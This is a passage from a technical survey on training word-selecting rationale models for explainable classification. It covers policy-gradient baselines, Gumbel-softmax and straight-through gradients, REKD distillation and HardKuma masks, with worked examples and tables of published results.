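$$\mathbb{E}_z\!\left[b\,\frac{\partial \log p_\phi(z\mid x)}{\partial\phi}\right]=b\sum_z\frac{\partial p_\phi(z\mid x)}{\partial\phi}=b\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\phi}\,1=0.$$

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that the baseline may depend on the state (here, the text) but not on the action (the sampled mask).

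*BanditSum* (2018) trains a model to pick sentences for a summary, a closely related problem, and considers several baselines, including a running average of past rewards. This average takes almost no computation, but it is the same for every text, so all masks for a difficult text look bad and all masks for an easy one look good.

A baseline that averages the cost over several masks for the same text corrects for the text's difficulty but requires more classifier runs. Each mask's baseline should average only the other masks' costs, so that it doesn't depend on the mask itself. If the average includes all $K$ masks, the expected gradient is only $(K-1)/K$ of the true gradient, or half of it with two masks.

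*BanditSum* uses as its baseline the reward for the model's greedy selection, which is the one it would make at test time. For a selector, this takes one extra classifier run per text. Training then makes a sampled mask more likely only if it earns a higher reward than the greedy mask.

The mean cost is a sensible default baseline but not always the best choice. *MMR1* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning for a model that reasons about images and text, presents a proof that the mean reward minimises the variance. The one-word example contradicts this once the selection probability moves away from 0.5. At 0.9, the true gradient is −0.036 and the mean cost is 0.24. With 0.24 as the baseline, the gradient estimate is −0.004 if the word is kept and −0.324 if it is dropped. With a baseline of 0.56, the estimate is −0.036 in both cases, removing the variance. The proof is wrong because it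 relies on the log-probability's gradient having the same size for every action, whereas here it is nine times larger for dropping the word than for keeping it.

The baseline that does minimise the total variance weights each cost by the squared length of that gradient, $g$:

$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}_z\big[\lVert g\rVert^2\,\text{cost}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_z\big[\lVert g\rVert^2\big]}.$$

*MMR1* also gives this formula, crediting Greensmith and colleagues (2004), and notes that estimating its value requires extra samples. The distinction matters most late in training, when most selection probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and the rare samples that include an unlikely choice produce very large gradient estimates.

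### A baseline network that receives the full text

A control variate is a quantity that one subtracts to cancel noise and whose effect on the average is known. The baselines above are the simplest kind. *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019), a method for selecting input features separately for each example, gets its baseline from a third network. This network predicts the label from the complete input and is trained alongside the selector and the classifier.

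Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, write out the objective. Turned into a cost to minimise, it is

$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[-\log q(y\mid z\odot x)\;+\;\log q_{\text{full}}(y\mid x)\;+\;\lambda\sum_t z_t\Big],$$

where $q$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the true label and $q_{\text{full}}$ the one that the baseline network gives. The middle term is the same for every mask of a text. As Jethani and colleagues note, it therefore doesn't change the objective of the selector or the classifier.

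Subtracting the baseline network's loss on the full text corrects for how hard each text is. Suppose the true label of one review is surprising, so the baseline network has a loss of 1.2 and the classifier, given only the selected words, has a loss of 1.3. For a second, plain review, the losses are 0.1 and 0.2. Subtracting a running average of 0.75 from the classifier's loss would make the first selection look bad and the second good. Subtracting the full-text loss gives 0.1 for both, which is the increase in loss from using only the selected words.

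This correction removes only part of the noise. The full text usually predicts better than a typical sampled mask, so its loss is below the mean cost and most adjusted costs remain positive. In the one-word example at probability 0.5, a good baseline network would have a loss of 0.2. The two estimates become 0 and −0.2, so their standard deviation falls from 0.2 to 0.1, whereas subtracting the mean cost reduced it to zero. The full-text loss is also the same for all masks of a text, so it can't remove the noise from the other 144 words.

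The baseline network plays no part in predictions after training, so the classifier still receives only the selected words. The baseline also does not change what the objective rewards, so the selector can still learn label encoding, which is Jethani and colleagues' main criticism of the method.

### Noise that baselines leave

Some of the remaining noise is avoidable. Bastings and colleagues point out that the 2016 model computes its penalties on sampled masks. If the selector chooses each word independently, one can differentiate the expected penalties instead, so only the prediction error has to be estimated by sampling. The benefit is clearest for the switch penalty. When every word has a selection probability of 0.5, changing the probability of a word inside the text doesn't change the expected number of switches, so the true gradient of this penalty is zero, but the sampled version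 still adds noise to every update.

To remove the noise from other words exactly, one can take each word in turn, hold the rest of the mask fixed, run the classifier with and without that word, and multiply the difference in cost by $p_t(1-p_t)$. In the 145-word example this gives exactly −0.1 for every word, but it takes 146 classifier runs per mask.

*Select and Attend* (2019) reports that the variance problem becomes worse when more than one selection is valid. The paper trains a selector to choose the content that a text generator should mention, using policy gradients on the same kind of lower bound as the rationale models. For example, if a review praises the colour twice, dropping either remark does little harm as long as the other remains, so the apparent value of each depends on the rest of the mask. The paper also pre-trains its selector on automatically derived targets to speed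 up convergence. A builder of a rationale model could do the same with a rough heuristic, such as a list of sentiment words, though the heuristic may influence which rationale the model selects after training.

### The 2016 experiments on beer reviews

Lei and colleagues trained a separate model for each of three aspects, on reviews chosen to weaken the correlation between the ratings, and held out 10,000 reviews for development. They tuned the length penalty until the independent and sequential selectors kept similar amounts of text. They chose which epoch (pass through the training data) to keep using the objective function on the development reviews, not the sentence labels.

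They compared the selectors with two other ways of picking words. One took the highest-weighted words from an attention model, up to the same share of the text. The other took the features with the largest weights from a support vector machine, a linear classifier over single words and word pairs. The table shows the percentage of selected words that lay in sentences about the right aspect. Every method selected 13 or 14% of the words for look and 7% for each of smell and palate.

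| Method | Look | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Sequential selector, Lei and colleagues | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |
| Sampled-mask selector, reimplemented by Bastings and colleagues | 94.8 | 95.1 | 80.5 |

The selector scores 15.7, 6.7 and 14.9 points higher than attention, and the reimplementation confirms that the result does not depend on one group's code. Some of the difference may come from the switch penalty, which the attention model did not have. With the penalty, a phrase that starts in the right sentence will mostly stay there.

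These percentages measure agreement with the aspect sentences, so they measure plausibility rather than faithfulness. A dominant selector that chose a high look rating because of "delicious" but passed only "ruby" to the classifier would score 100%. A model that predicted look from remarks about flavour, and selected exactly those remarks, would score near zero even though its rationale correctly showed the evidence it used. The measure also ignores omissions, so a selector that keeps only one word from the right sentence scores 100%.

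For smell, both selectors had low precision in the early epochs and reached high precision only after what Lei and colleagues describe as a few epochs of exploration. Selectors learn slowly at first because the predictions of an untrained classifier hardly depend on the words it receives. All masks therefore have similar prediction errors, so the useful part of the selector's gradient is close to zero and noise dominates it.

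The penalties, by contrast, affect the selector from the first training step. With selection probabilities of 0.5 and penalty weights of 0.0003 and 0.0006, a 145-word review has an expected penalty of about 0.065, roughly seven times the squared error of a classifier trained on the full text. The selector can reduce this penalty immediately by dropping words, before the classifier has learned to use them. This plausibly explains why some runs end with a selector that keeps nothing, and it is a reason to introduce the penalties gradually.

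### The 2016 experiments on question retrieval

The second task was to find similar questions on AskUbuntu, a forum about the Ubuntu operating system. Lei and colleagues had 167,000 questions, each with a title and a longer body, and 16,000 pairs that users had identified as similar. For this task, a network that turns the selected words into a vector replaces the classifier, and training brings the vectors of similar questions closer together than those of unrelated ones. In the test, the model ranked 20 candidates for each query. The score is mean average precision, which is high when the truly similar questions are near the top.

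| Text used | Share of words | Development score | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 10.1% | 56.5 | 60.0 |
| Body | 89.9% | 54.2 | 53.0 |
| Independent selector | 9.7% | 55.7 | 53.6 |
| Independent selector | 19.7% | 56.3 | 52.6 |
| Sequential selector | 11.6% | 56.1 | 54.6 |
| Sequential selector | 32.8% | 56.5 | 55.6 |

The paper highlights a development score of 56.5, which is close to the score from using the titles. On the test questions, the best selector reached 55.6, against 60.0 for the titles. Three of the four runs still beat the full body, by 0.6 to 2.6 points, which suggests that dropping irrelevant detail can help retrieval. With 400 annotated queries for development and testing together, differences this small are weak evidence that one selector is better than another.

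The retrieval score measures whether the selected words are good enough to do the task. Nobody has to mark words by hand to compute it, and the selections needn't resemble what a person would choose. Some of them were error messages, which rarely appear in titles but identify a technical problem very well. Lei and colleagues did a similar check on the beer reviews. Their model predicted all the ratings from a small share of the words, with an error close to that of their best full-text classifier.

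### Later experience with the method

In 2019, Bastings and colleagues trained a policy-gradient model on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains sentences from film reviews in five classes from very negative to very positive. The model reached 42.2% accuracy using about 40% of the text, compared with 47.4% for a classifier that used all of it. Their own continuous alternative lost less accuracy. When they adjusted the policy-gradient model's penalty weights automatically to reach a chosen selection rate, training became unstable, and the selector sometimes kept every word. In 2020, Jain and colleagues used BERT and found that results for this kind of model varied widely with the random seed.

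Researchers still use rewards to train selectors, as *LookThere!* shows for image patches, but many now prefer an end-to-end differentiable objective. *Hide&Seek*, a 2026 conference paper on selecting features for each example, says that one of the problems with earlier selector–predictor methods is that they are not differentiable, which can slow training. It replaces the sampled choice with a model that gradients can pass through.

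## Training the selector with Gumbel-softmax and straight-through gradients

A policy gradient gives the selector one number per sampled mask, the loss. If mask entries could take values between 0 and 1, backpropagation through the classifier would give it one number per word, showing how the loss would change if the mask let through slightly more of that word. Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, and Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, independently proposed the same way of doing this, now usually called Gumbel-softmax. Liu and colleagues credit a 2018 paper by Bao and colleagues with bringing it to rationale models, where it has since largely replaced policy gradients. Dai and Goebel call it a standard component, and *MIL-BERT* (2026) describes REINFORCE as the method used before Gumbel-softmax became popular.

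### From a logit to a soft mask value

The selector gives a word the logit $a$, which corresponds to a selection probability of $\sigma(a)$, where $\sigma(v)=1/(1+e^{-v})$ is the sigmoid function. Three steps turn the logit into a soft mask value $\tilde z$:

1. Draw $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute the noise $\ell=\log u-\log(1-u)$, which has a logistic distribution.
2. Add the noise to the logit and divide the sum by a positive number $\tau$, the temperature.
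3. Apply the sigmoid.

$$\tilde z=\sigma\!\left(\frac{a+\ell}{\tau}\right),\qquad \frac{\partial \tilde z}{\partial a}=\frac{\tilde z\,(1-\tilde z)}{\tau}.$$

Logistic noise is the right choice because it makes $a+\ell$ positive with probability exactly $\sigma(a)$, so rounding $\tilde z$ gives an ordinary sampled mask entry at any temperature. At low temperatures, most values of $\tilde z$ are close to 0 or 1. All the randomness comes from $u$, which does not depend on the selector, so $\tilde z$ is a smooth function of the logit for any given draw of $u$, and gradients can pass through $\tilde z$.

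The name "Gumbel" comes from the general version, which chooses among several options by adding Gumbel noise to each option's logit and applying a softmax. With only two options, keep and drop, the result depends on the difference between the two noise terms, which follows a logistic distribution. Dai and Goebel's selector outputs two logits per word, which is equivalent to using their difference as $a$.

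### One word with a logit of 0.4

A logit of 0.4 gives a selection probability of 0.60. With $u=0.6$, the noise is 0.405 and the sum is 0.805, so a hard mask would keep the word. With $u=0.4$, the noise is −0.405 and the sum is −0.005, just below zero, so the mask would drop it.

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Soft value for $u=0.6$ | 0.69 | 0.9997 |
| Derivative for $u=0.6$ | 0.21 | 0.003 |
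| Soft value for $u=0.4$ | 0.499 | 0.486 |
| Derivative for $u=0.4$ | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Average derivative over all draws | 0.164 | 0.239 |
| Standard deviation of the derivative | 0.08 | 0.59 |

The derivative should average 0.240, the rate at which the selection probability changes with the logit. At temperature 1 it hardly varies from draw to draw, but its average is about a third too small. At temperature 0.1 the average is almost exactly right, but about four draws in five give a derivative below 0.1, and the rest, which are close to the threshold, give values of up to 2.5. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces bias but increases variance. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions for Discrete Stochasticity* (2021) states more generally that the gradient is unbiased for the objective with soft values but biased for the objective with hard ones.

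Even at temperature 0.1, the noise can be much smaller than with a policy gradient. In the earlier example of a 145-word review, every word has a selection probability of 0.5 and lowers the loss by 0.4 when kept. The policy gradient for one word averaged −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1.2, and the other 144 words caused nearly all of that noise. If the loss is also linear for selection values between 0 and 1, backpropagation gives each word its own slope of −0.4, and the other words add no noise. The estimate then averages −0.067 with a standard deviation of 0.03 at temperature 1, and −0.099 with a standard deviation of 0.24 at temperature 0.1. A real classifier isn't linear, so the other words still add some noise.

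This is also the reason for annealing, or lowering the temperature during training. Jang and colleagues start at a high temperature, where gradients are smooth, and end at a small one above zero, where soft values are close to hard ones. For one of their tasks they used the schedule $\tau=\max(0.5,\,e^{-rt})$, where $t$ is the training step and $r$ is either 0.00001 or 0.0001. Annealing is common, but the original papers offer little evidence for it. Jang and colleagues kept the temperature at 1 on their other task and found no need to lower it. Maddison and colleagues held all temperatures fixed and did not find annealing important either.

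### What soft masks let through

A classifier trained on soft masks never receives a text with words missing. In the example at temperature 1, the word that a hard mask would drop still reaches the classifier at half strength. A very small mask value doesn't solve the problem either, because a word vector multiplied by 0.01 still points in the same direction, and the classifier can learn to scale it back up. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) warns that only a true zero is guaranteed to mask an input completely.

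*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) measured a similar leak in models where one network scores a set of named concepts and a second predicts the label from those scores. Some of its test data was designed so that the concepts carried no information about the label. The second network still reached high accuracy on this data when given the soft scores, but fell to about 0.5, the level of guessing, when given scores rounded to 0 or 1. The extra accuracy must have come from information that rounding removed.

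If a rationale model trained with soft masks still uses them at test time, the highlighted words don't show exactly what the classifier received. Switching to hard masks fixes this, but the classifier then loses words with low mask values that it had learned to use. *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022) describes a model that makes this switch, training on soft masks and keeping only the top-scoring words at test time.

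Such a switch can lower performance because the best soft value may lie strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the loss for one word is $0.6-1.2z+0.8z^2$, where $z$ is the soft value. The loss is 0.6 if the word is dropped and 0.2 if it is kept, but only 0.15 at $z=0.75$, so training moves $z$ towards 0.75, which the finished model cannot use. Maddison and colleagues call this drop in performance an integrality gap. They show that for a yes-or-no choice at a temperature of 1 or less, the distribution of soft values has no peak between 0 and 1, which makes it hard for the selector to consistently produce values near 0.75. *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021) adds a constraint that pushes values towards 0 and 1 during training. Stretched distributions, such as HardKuma, sometimes produce exact zeros and ones.

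The gap is not always large. Jang and colleagues trained on soft samples and tested on hard ones, and still got better results than by training on hard samples with straight-through gradients. With binary variables, soft training gave a test loss of 58.5, against 59.3 for straight-through training, on completing images of handwritten digits, and 105.0 against 111.5 on modelling whole images. But those tasks didn't involve explanations, and a low loss doesn't rule out leakage during training.

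Two current methods deliberately keep soft masks but change what replaces the masked part of the input. In *Hide&Seek*, a feature with weight 0.1 becomes one tenth its own value plus nine tenths a value drawn at random from that feature's distribution in the data. The predictor can't undo this by scaling because it has no access to the random value. The paper tests the method on tables, images and gene measurements, so its value for text is still an open question. Brinner and Zarrieß blend each word towards a fixed, uninformative vector, which scaling could in principle undo. However, they train the classifier on the unaltered text, so training doesn't teach it to recover words with low weights.

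### Straight-through gradients

The straight-through version rounds the soft value to 0 or 1 in the forward pass, so the classifier receives only whole words, and uses the derivative of the soft value in the backward pass. In code this takes one line:

$$z=\text{round}(\tilde z)+\tilde z-\text{stop}(\tilde z),$$

where "stop" marks a quantity that backpropagation treats as a constant. The last two terms cancel in value, which leaves the hard mask, but only the middle one has a gradient. The idea goes back to *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons* (2013), which proposed simply ignoring the derivative of the threshold.

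The classifier now trains on the kind of input it will receive in use, and the length penalty counts whole words. Dropped words also get a gradient, because backpropagation can compute how the loss would change if a small fraction of a dropped word reached the classifier. This works only if the model blanks out dropped words instead of deleting them.

*GeoMotionGPT* (2026), which converts human movement into discrete codes, shows how much the hard forward pass can matter. Removing the straight-through step alone raised the final validation loss from 0.3589 to 0.9908, and 323 of the 512 codes went unused. In a setting closer to rationales, *Are Compact Rationales Free?* (2026) compares soft and straight-through selectors for patches of pathology slides. The straight-through selector picks exactly the required number of patches in both training and testing, though the method still uses a small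 penalty to stabilise the scores near the cut-off.

The straight-through gradient is biased because, as *Unbiased Single-Queried Gradient for Combinatorial Objective* (2026) explains, the backward pass differentiates a computation that the forward pass did not carry out. The selector's true gradient depends on the difference in loss between keeping and dropping a word. Wang and Bui (2026), in *Beyond ReinMax*, describe how the straight-through gradient estimates this difference from the slope of the loss at whichever choice the model sampled. This estimate is correct if the loss changes linearly between the two choices, but not in general.

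With the cost curve above, keeping the word changes the cost by −0.4. The slope of the curve is −1.2 at zero and +0.4 at one. In the simplest straight-through version, where the backward pass uses the selection probability without noise, a word with a selection probability of 0.9 gets an average slope of

$$0.1\times(-1.2)+0.9\times 0.4=+0.24.$$

The gradient has the wrong sign, so training makes the selector less likely to keep a word it should keep. The probability of keeping the word falls to 0.75, where the slopes average zero. Although the classifier receives only hard masks, the selector ends up at the same unusable compromise as with soft masks.

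Gumbel noise changes this result. At a low temperature, nearly all of the gradient comes from draws close to the threshold, and about half of those keep the word. The average slope therefore approaches the midpoint of −1.2 and +0.4, which is the correct −0.4. The average is correct only because this cost curve is a parabola. If the cost were flat near 0 and 1 and fell steeply in between, both slopes would be close to zero and the selector would learn almost nothing about the word at any temperature. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the straight-through gradient remains biased even as the relaxation becomes sharper.

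At temperature 1, a 2023 method called ReinMax reduces the bias by using, on average, the mean of the slopes at both ends, but its estimates are noisier. Wang and Bui measured a standard deviation of 7.4 for ReinMax and 2.7 for straight-through on a small generative model, and they propose variants of ReinMax with less noise. It is unclear whether this would improve rationales, since they tested generative models.

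Most people who build these models accept the bias in the straight-through gradient. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) argues that training needs only a useful direction, not an unbiased gradient, and reports good results in its own applications. This is a reasonable defence of the method as a way to reach low loss, but it is weaker for explanations, because a biased gradient can change which words the model selects even when accuracy stays the same.

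### A current recipe: REKD

Dai and Goebel's *Learn from A Rationalist* gives a complete recipe for a model of this kind and adds knowledge distillation, which trains a small "student" network to match the outputs of a larger "teacher". They call the method REKD, for rationale extraction with knowledge distillation.

Without the teacher, training works as follows:

- **Networks.** The selector and the classifier start from the same pretrained model, a version of BERT for text or a vision transformer (ViT) for images.
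- **Mask.** Each token or image patch gets a hard mask entry with a straight-through gradient, and dropped ones become zero vectors.
- **Temperature.** It falls exponentially from 5 to 0.1, with an update every 100 steps. If the schedule spans all 35 epochs, the temperature passes 1 in the fifteenth.
- **Loss.** Cross-entropy plus the squared length penalty, with a target of 10% of the tokens for text and 15% of the patches for images. For the weight of the length loss they tried several values and took the one with the lowest development loss among those that kept the selection rate within one percentage point of the target.
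- **Optimisation.** The AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.00001 and batches of 32. They keep the version with the lowest loss on development data.
- **Repetition.** Ten runs with different random seeds.

A starting temperature of 5 changes only the gradient, because the hard mask is the same at any temperature. With soft masks, 5 would be far too high, since nearly every word would come through at around half strength. In the example with logit 0.4, the derivative at temperature 5 is about 0.05 for either draw, so it is too small but varies very little between draws. AdamW rescales gradients, so the small size matters less than it would with plain gradient descent.

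For REKD, they first train a teacher, a selector–classifier model built on the largest network. The student then minimises

$$0.3\,L_{\text{own}}+0.7\left[0.5\sum_t \text{KL}\big(\tilde z_t^{\,\text{teacher}}\,\|\,\tilde z_t^{\,\text{student}}\big)+\tau^2\,\text{KL}\big(\hat y^{\,\text{teacher}}\,\|\,\hat y^{\,\text{student}}\big)\right].$$

$L_{\text{own}}$ is the loss described above. The first Kullback–Leibler term compares the two selectors word by word, treating each soft value as the probability of keeping that word, and the second compares the predicted class probabilities. Both terms use the current temperature, so the student first matches soft versions of the teacher's choices and later matches versions closer to 0 or 1. As the formula is written, the soft values of both networks include random noise. If the networks draw this noise separately, even two identical selectors have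 a positive loss, so a reimplementation should probably use the same draws for both.

The table shows average accuracy in per cent on IMDB film reviews (positive or negative) and on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 with 10 classes and CIFAR-100 with its labels grouped into 20 classes.

| Data | Network | Full input | Selection, no teacher | Selection, REKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | BERT-base (teacher) | 91.4 | 91.2 | – |
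| IMDB | BERT-small | 88.9 | 88.1 | 90.6 |
| IMDB | BERT-mini | 87.7 | 86.3 | 89.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-base (teacher) | 98.4 | 96.4 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-small | 98.1 | 88.9 | 96.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-tiny | 96.8 | 79.7 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-base (teacher) | 94.7 | 83.0 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-small | 94.4 | 77.9 | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-tiny | 90.3 | 64.5 | 77.7 |

Without a teacher, small networks lose far more accuracy from selection than large ones. On CIFAR-10, ViT-tiny loses 17.1 points and ViT-base loses 2.0. Distillation recovers 13.9 of ViT-tiny's 17.1 points and reduces the standard deviation across its ten runs from 5.4 points to 0.3. Without distillation, someone who trains a small selector only once could easily mistake a lucky seed for an improvement.

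On IMDB the distilled students outperform networks of the same size that take the whole review as input. The full-text networks were trained without a teacher, so this result does not show that selecting words improves prediction. A fair comparison would also distil BERT-base into the full-text networks.

In further experiments on CIFAR-10, most of the gain came from matching the teacher's selections. ViT-small scored 96.7% when it matched only these, almost as much as with the complete method. When it matched only the teacher's predictions, it scored 70.2%, well below the 88.9% it reached without a teacher. A student that learned from a selector–classifier model of its own size reached 91.1%. The small classifier can evidently make good use of the right patches, but finding them from the label alone is difficult. Training from the label alone can also leave the selector and classifier stuck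 in a poor outcome known as interlocking.

Dai and Goebel say that, to their knowledge, they are the first to use distillation in rationale extraction. Antognini and Faltings (2021), in *Rationalization through Concepts*, had already trained a rationale model to match the predictions of a teacher that read the full text and selected nothing. REKD is new in also matching the teacher's selections, and the CIFAR-10 experiments suggest that this is responsible for the improvement.

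All these results measure accuracy at a given selection rate, not faithfulness. Dai and Goebel chose this measure deliberately. They object to scoring rationales by their overlap with human markings, because a model that predicts cancer from the name of a hospital should show the hospital's name, even if it looks implausible. This is a good argument against judging rationales by plausibility, but high accuracy doesn't show why the selector chose its words. A teacher that signals the label through its choice of words would also produce accurate students, because they learn to copy its choices. Dai and Goebel expect distillation to make such signalling harder by restricting the student's selector, but they don't test this.

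## Training the selector with the HardKuma distribution

Soft Gumbel-softmax masks pass part of every word to the classifier. The straight-through version prevents this, but its gradient is biased. In 2019, Bastings and colleagues proposed a third kind of mask, whose entries are drawn from a distribution they called HardKuma, short for Hard Kumaraswamy. Each entry is exactly 0 on some draws, exactly 1 on others, and a fraction on the rest. Because entries can take any value between 0 and 1, ordinary backpropagation can train the selector.

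### Draw, stretch and clip

The Kumaraswamy distribution produces numbers between 0 and 1. Two positive parameters, $a$ and $b$, set its shape, and the selector computes both for every word. If both are below 1, draws pile up near 0 and 1. If both equal 1, all values are equally likely, and if both are above 1 there is a single hump in between. Raising $a$ moves the draws towards 1, and raising $b$ moves them towards 0. The probability of a draw no larger than $k$ is

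$$F(k)=1-(1-k^a)^b.$$

This formula is easy to invert, which gives a simple way to sample a mask entry:

1. Draw $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and convert it with the inverse distribution function, $k=F^{-1}(u)=\big(1-(1-u)^{1/b}\big)^{1/a}$.
2. Stretch the range to run from $l<0$ to $r>1$, so that $t=l+(r-l)\,k$.
3. Clip the result to $z=\min(1,\max(0,t))$.

With $a=b=0.5$ and a range from −0.1 to 1.1, a uniform draw of 0.5 gives $k=0.5625$ and $t=0.575$. Clipping leaves $t$ unchanged, so the classifier receives the word's vector multiplied by 0.575. A draw of 0.1 gives $k=0.036$ and $t=-0.057$, which clipping sets to exactly 0.

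Everything that the stretch pushes below 0 becomes 0, and everything above 1 becomes 1. The probabilities of the two exact values therefore follow directly from $F$:

$$P(z=0)=F\!\left(\frac{-l}{r-l}\right),\qquad P(z=1)=1-F\!\left(\frac{1-l}{r-l}\right).$$

In the example, the probability of exactly 0 is $F(1/12)=0.157$ and the probability of exactly 1 is $1-F(11/12)=0.206$, which leaves 0.637 for the values in between. Other shapes divide the probability differently. The last column gives the value the finished model uses, by a rule explained below.

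| $a$, $b$ | Exactly 0 | Fraction | Exactly 1 | Value at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.157 | 0.637 | 0.206 | 0.533 |
| 1, 1 | 0.083 | 0.833 | 0.083 | 0.5 |
| 0.5, 5 | 0.818 | 0.182 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 5, 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.901 | 1 |
| 0.05, 0.25 | 0.415 | 0.328 | 0.257 | 0 |

Louizos, Welling and Kingma introduced the stretch-and-clip step in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (2017) to remove weights from a network during training. They applied it to Gumbel-softmax values and called the result the hard concrete distribution. Bastings and colleagues replaced the underlying distribution with the Kumaraswamy because it closely resembles the Beta distribution, whose shapes they found more intuitive. *Stick-Breaking Variational Autoencoders* (2016) had already used the Kumaraswamy in place of the Beta because its inverse CDF has a closed form, and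 noted that the two distributions coincide when $a$ or $b$ is 1.

*Stabilizing the Kumaraswamy Distribution* (Wasserman and Mateos, 2024) identified numerical instabilities in the inverse distribution function and the log-density, including in the PyTorch and TensorFlow versions. *A Minimum Variance Path Principle* (2026) also reports unstable gradients close to 0 and 1. The clip doesn't reliably protect a HardKuma selector from these instabilities. If rounding makes a derivative infinite, multiplying it by the clip's zero derivative gives NaN, which can then spread through the whole selector. It is safer to keep $u$ slightly away from 0 and 1 and to limit how extreme $a$ and $b$ can get.

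### Which gradient survives the clip

By the chain rule, the gradient of the prediction loss with respect to $a$ is a product of four factors:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial a}=\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial z}\times\frac{\partial z}{\partial t}\times(r-l)\times\frac{\partial k}{\partial a}.$$

The second factor is the derivative of the clip, which is 1 if $t$ lies between 0 and 1 and 0 if it lies outside. (At exactly 0 and 1 it is undefined, but the chance of drawing those values of $t$ is zero.) With $a=b=0.5$, this means:

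| Uniform draw | Mask entry | Change in entry per unit of $a$ | Change in entry per unit of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.575 | +0.78 | −1.25 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

When the clip sets a word's selection value to 0, the prediction loss gives no gradient for that word's $a$ and $b$, whereas a straight-through selector would still get one.

The length penalty still has a non-zero gradient, because it depends on the probability of a non-zero entry, not on the particular draw. For the example word, this probability rises by 0.43 per unit of $a$ and falls by 0.29 per unit of $b$. Reducing the penalty therefore lowers $a$ and raises $b$, which makes the word even more likely to be dropped. Only the switch penalty can make the word more likely to be kept, when the model usually keeps its neighbours.

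A useful word that is clipped to 0 on one draw can still recover, because other draws give it a gradient. At $a=b=0.5$, any $u$ between 0.157 and 0.794 gives a value between 0 and 1 and a full gradient. Louizos and colleagues argue that clipping also makes the gradient sparse for their own distribution, but that the clipped value changes smoothly when averaged over the noise, so training can still succeed. Recovery becomes less likely as the selector becomes more certain. If a word comes out as 0 on 99% of draws, the prediction loss affects its parameters on at most one draw in a hundred, so a word that the selector drops early may stay dropped.

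The resulting gradient is unbiased, which is one reason Bastings and colleagues gave for preferring this approach to straight-through gradients. As with soft Gumbel-softmax masks, it is unbiased only for the loss on masks that contain fractions.

### Expected length and expected switches

The length penalty counts every word whose mask entry is not exactly 0. Its expected value is the sum of the probabilities of a non-zero entry. Writing $c=-l/(r-l)$, which is $1/12$ for the range used here, and $q_i$ for the probability that word $i$ is non-zero,

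$$q_i=1-F(c)=(1-c^{a_i})^{b_i},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{selected words}]=\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i.$$

A switch occurs between two neighbours if one is zero and the other is not. If the selector draws the entries independently, the expected number is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{switches}]=\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\big[q_i(1-q_{i+1})+(1-q_i)\,q_{i+1}\big].$$

Both are smooth functions of the selector's outputs, so the penalties have no sampling noise. For a 145-word review in which every word has $a=b=0.5$, the expected length is 122 words and the expected number of switches is 38.

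For a sequential selector, the sums no longer have a closed form. Bastings and colleagues instead calculate each word's probability exactly, given the entries already sampled for earlier words, so some sampling noise returns.

The count treats all nonzero values equally, so a word passed on at 2% adds as much to the length as a word passed on in full. Louizos and colleagues regard this as an advantage over penalties on the size of the values, because it doesn't shrink the values that remain. For rationales, it also means that the penalty doesn't push fractional values toward 1.

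### Steering towards a selection rate

Instead of fixing a penalty weight, Bastings and colleagues state the selection rate they want and let training find the weight. If $R$ is the expected share of selected words and $d$ the target, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\lambda}\;\min_{\phi,\psi}\;\mathbb{E}[\text{prediction loss}]+\lambda\,(R-d).$$

This Lagrangian relaxation replaces the strict condition $R=d$ with a penalty whose weight $\lambda$ changes during training. Gradient descent updates the two networks to lower the whole expression, while $\lambda$ moves in the direction that raises it. $\lambda$ grows when the selector keeps too much text, because $R-d$ is then positive, and shrinks when the selector keeps too little. A second multiplier can control the number of switches in the same way.

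In *Taming VAEs*, Rezende and Viola (2018) give a practical update for such multipliers, developed for generative models. They average the constraint's value over recent batches, because single batches are noisy, and multiply $\lambda$ by the exponential of a small step times that average, which keeps $\lambda$ positive.

Suppose the step size is 0.01, the target selection rate is 13% and the selector keeps 30%. Each update multiplies $\lambda$ by $e^{0.01\times0.17}\approx1.0017$, so after 1,000 updates it is 5.5 times as large. $\lambda$ peaks when the selection rate reaches the target, so the rate may well fall below the target. At a rate of 5%, undoing a 5.5-fold increase takes more than 2,000 updates.

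Such an overshoot is dangerous if it leaves every word at 0, because the prediction loss then gives the selector no gradient, and a multiplier that can't become negative can only lower the selection rate or leave it unchanged. In the formula of Bastings and colleagues, $\lambda$ can be negative, which could reward the selector for keeping more words. Anyone using the multiplicative update should start with a small step and monitor the selection rate as well as the loss.

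### The 2019 experiments

On the beer reviews, Bastings and colleagues compared HardKuma with their own version of the 2016 policy-gradient model. They set the target rates to match the earlier work and reached them exactly. They chose a fixed weight for the switch penalty from four values. Precision is again the percentage of selected words that lie in sentences about the right aspect.

| Aspect | Share selected | Precision, policy gradient | Precision, HardKuma |
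|---|---|---|---|
| Look | 13% | 94.8 | 98.1 |
| Smell | 7% | 95.1 | 96.8 |
| Palate | 7% | 80.5 | 89.8 |

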